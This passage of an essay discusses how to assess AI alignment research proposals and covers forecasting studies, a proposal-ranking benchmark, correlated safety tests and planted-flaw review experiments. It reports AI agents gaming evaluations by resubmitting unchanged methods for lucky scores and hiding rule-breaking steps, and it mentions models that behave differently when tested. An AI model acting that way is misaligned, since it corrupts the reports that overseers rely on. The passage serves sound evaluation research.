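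Another possible reason, according to Karger and colleagues, is that people look for evidence to confirm their opinions when they don't expect to be proven wrong soon. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That isn't strong evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks the danger is decades away should forecast the same way. They also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without bias.

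By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous such AI would be.

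People are also stubborn in arguments outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. Only about 34% said that either side had changed its beliefs, while 24% said that nobody had and 41% said it was complicated. Many still came away with a better understanding of where each theory applied. For someone assessing a proposal, the most useful result of a discussion may be a clear account of why two experts disagree.

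### Choosing between research proposals

Discussion may make it easier for experts to say which of two research proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals Claude had written. For each set of proposals, four researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of the other pair, which hadn't heard the discussion. This is a good design because two people can't raise the measured agreement simply by giving in to each other.

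Agreement between the pairs was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards, but the second figure counts only the judgments in which researchers had strong confidence. Because Baig and colleagues combined discussion with this confidence filter, the 15-point rise isn't the effect of discussion alone. In the transcripts, some disagreements arose only because one person had misread the proposal. A colleague can correct that quickly, which is one plausible reason why discussion would help.

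Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised human agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. This is another reason to use models' objections and ignore their overall verdicts. But the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

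### Safety assessments that look convincing

Some developers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI agents, which would both write proposals and produce the evidence for them. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this could lead to convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

Part of their argument concerns errors in individual studies. Agents trained on human approval, like debaters trained on a judge's verdict, will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

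The other part concerns how studies add up. Suppose a safe model always passes each of ten tests, while an unsafe one passes each test half the time. A reviewer who starts out undecided sees the model pass all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe is now only 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption and would pass any model. The chance that the model is unsafe is then

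$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 9\%$$

Even if each test was done correctly, a reviewer who treats them as independent underestimates the risk about ninetyfold. A hundred more tests that share the assumption would hardly change the 9% risk.

Replying to the post by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader argued that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and discount it. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, since a million AI-generated papers might shift opinion only as much as a few thousand human ones. This seems right about cautious readers, but a company with a release date may not be cautious. The argument also depends on people discounting by about the right amount, which is difficult when they can't tell which papers are wrong.

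Another reader worried about mistakes in how researchers frame the problem. Before 2008, banks estimated the risk of mortgage investments from a period when house prices had only risen, and careful mathematics couldn't correct for that. Aircraft have flown into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. It took researchers from outside the engineering teams to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing.

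A third reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many the tests cover, which replaces one large judgment with many smaller checks. The reader accepted that these checks don't solve the problem of combining related evidence, and that a system that behaves differently when tested would still be hard to assess.

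Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. He proposes starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, and using the results to help automate the rest. Some evidence already supports the first step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best training methods reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the agents hadn't seen. These methods also beat the best ideas from experienced researchers, although the researchers, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

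Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, so their success doesn't rebut Bowkis and colleagues' argument about work that relies on human judgment. Even on these problems, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

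### A test with planted flaws

Researchers can measure whether a discussion helps reviewers find mistakes by giving them proposals with known flaws. Suppose a panel reviews 40 proposals, 20 of which contain a flaw that the organiser has planted. The reviewers flag the ones they think are flawed, discuss them all, and then decide again:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals flagged, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
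| Sound proposals flagged, out of 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 40 | 10 + 16 = 26 | 14 + 12 = 26 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |

After discussion, the reviewers caught 40% more flaws, but they also rejected twice as many sound proposals, and their accuracy didn't change. Counting only the flaws caught would make discussion look like an improvement, when it had only made the reviewers more suspicious.

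More suspicion may still be worthwhile if missing a flaw is much worse than rejecting a sound proposal. But the panel could probably have become more suspicious without a meeting. To check whether discussion did more than raise suspicion, the organiser can ask reviewers beforehand for the probability that each proposal is flawed, then take the 22 proposals with the highest probabilities, since the panel flagged 22 after discussion. If 14 of those are flawed, the reviewers would have done equally well by lowering their threshold for flagging. If only 12 are, the discussion helped them choose which proposals to flag.

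Reviewers should also have to name the flaw, since they can reject a bad proposal for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this kind of test, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts marked the errors in long solutions or confirmed that they were correct. Several models were about equally good at telling whether a science solution was flawed, but GPT-4o was worse than the others at saying what the flaw was.

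The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model correctly identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the apparent failures may be due to ambiguous cases. Still, a safety argument with a true conclusion and faulty reasoning is dangerous, because developers may apply the same reasoning to a model that isn't safe.

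Newer models have the same weakness. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a translation of mathematics into formal language has changed its meaning. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective ones. When the researchers removed context needed for a verdict, Astra usually made its own assumption about what was missing and gave a definite answer anyway. A test of reviewers should therefore include some proposals that omit a crucial detail, where the right response is that it's impossible to tell.

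A version of Cox's experiment could use such a test. Each model would first read a proposal alone, list its objections and give a probability that it is flawed. Some models would then hold the dialogue, while others would review the proposal again alone, using the same number of words. The prompts would ask for the most serious flaw, if there is one, not for common ground. Afterwards every model would answer again in private. A person who didn't know which answers came from the dialogue would score whether each model had named the planted flaw.

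Forty proposals would be too few for this. If discussion corrected eight wrong verdicts and overturned four right ones, accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, but that could easily happen by chance. Testing several hundred would be better, and is affordable with models but probably not with human experts.

The organiser also needs sound proposals, but nobody can guarantee that an alignment proposal is sound. One option is to use proposals for experiments that researchers have since carried out. Reviewers may still find a real flaw that the organiser missed, so an independent expert should check every objection before counting it as a false alarm.

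Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws they planted may differ from the errors of deceptive models or of models trained to debate. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the errors that matter most are those that reviewers miss. The organiser could imitate these by having a model write many flawed proposals, keeping those that fool one group of reviewers, and using them to test discussion with another group. Some of the flaws should involve how evidence is combined, such as two reassuring studies that depend on the same doubtful assumption. Ideally, someone from another field would plant a few, because organisers can't plant a mistake they would make themselves.
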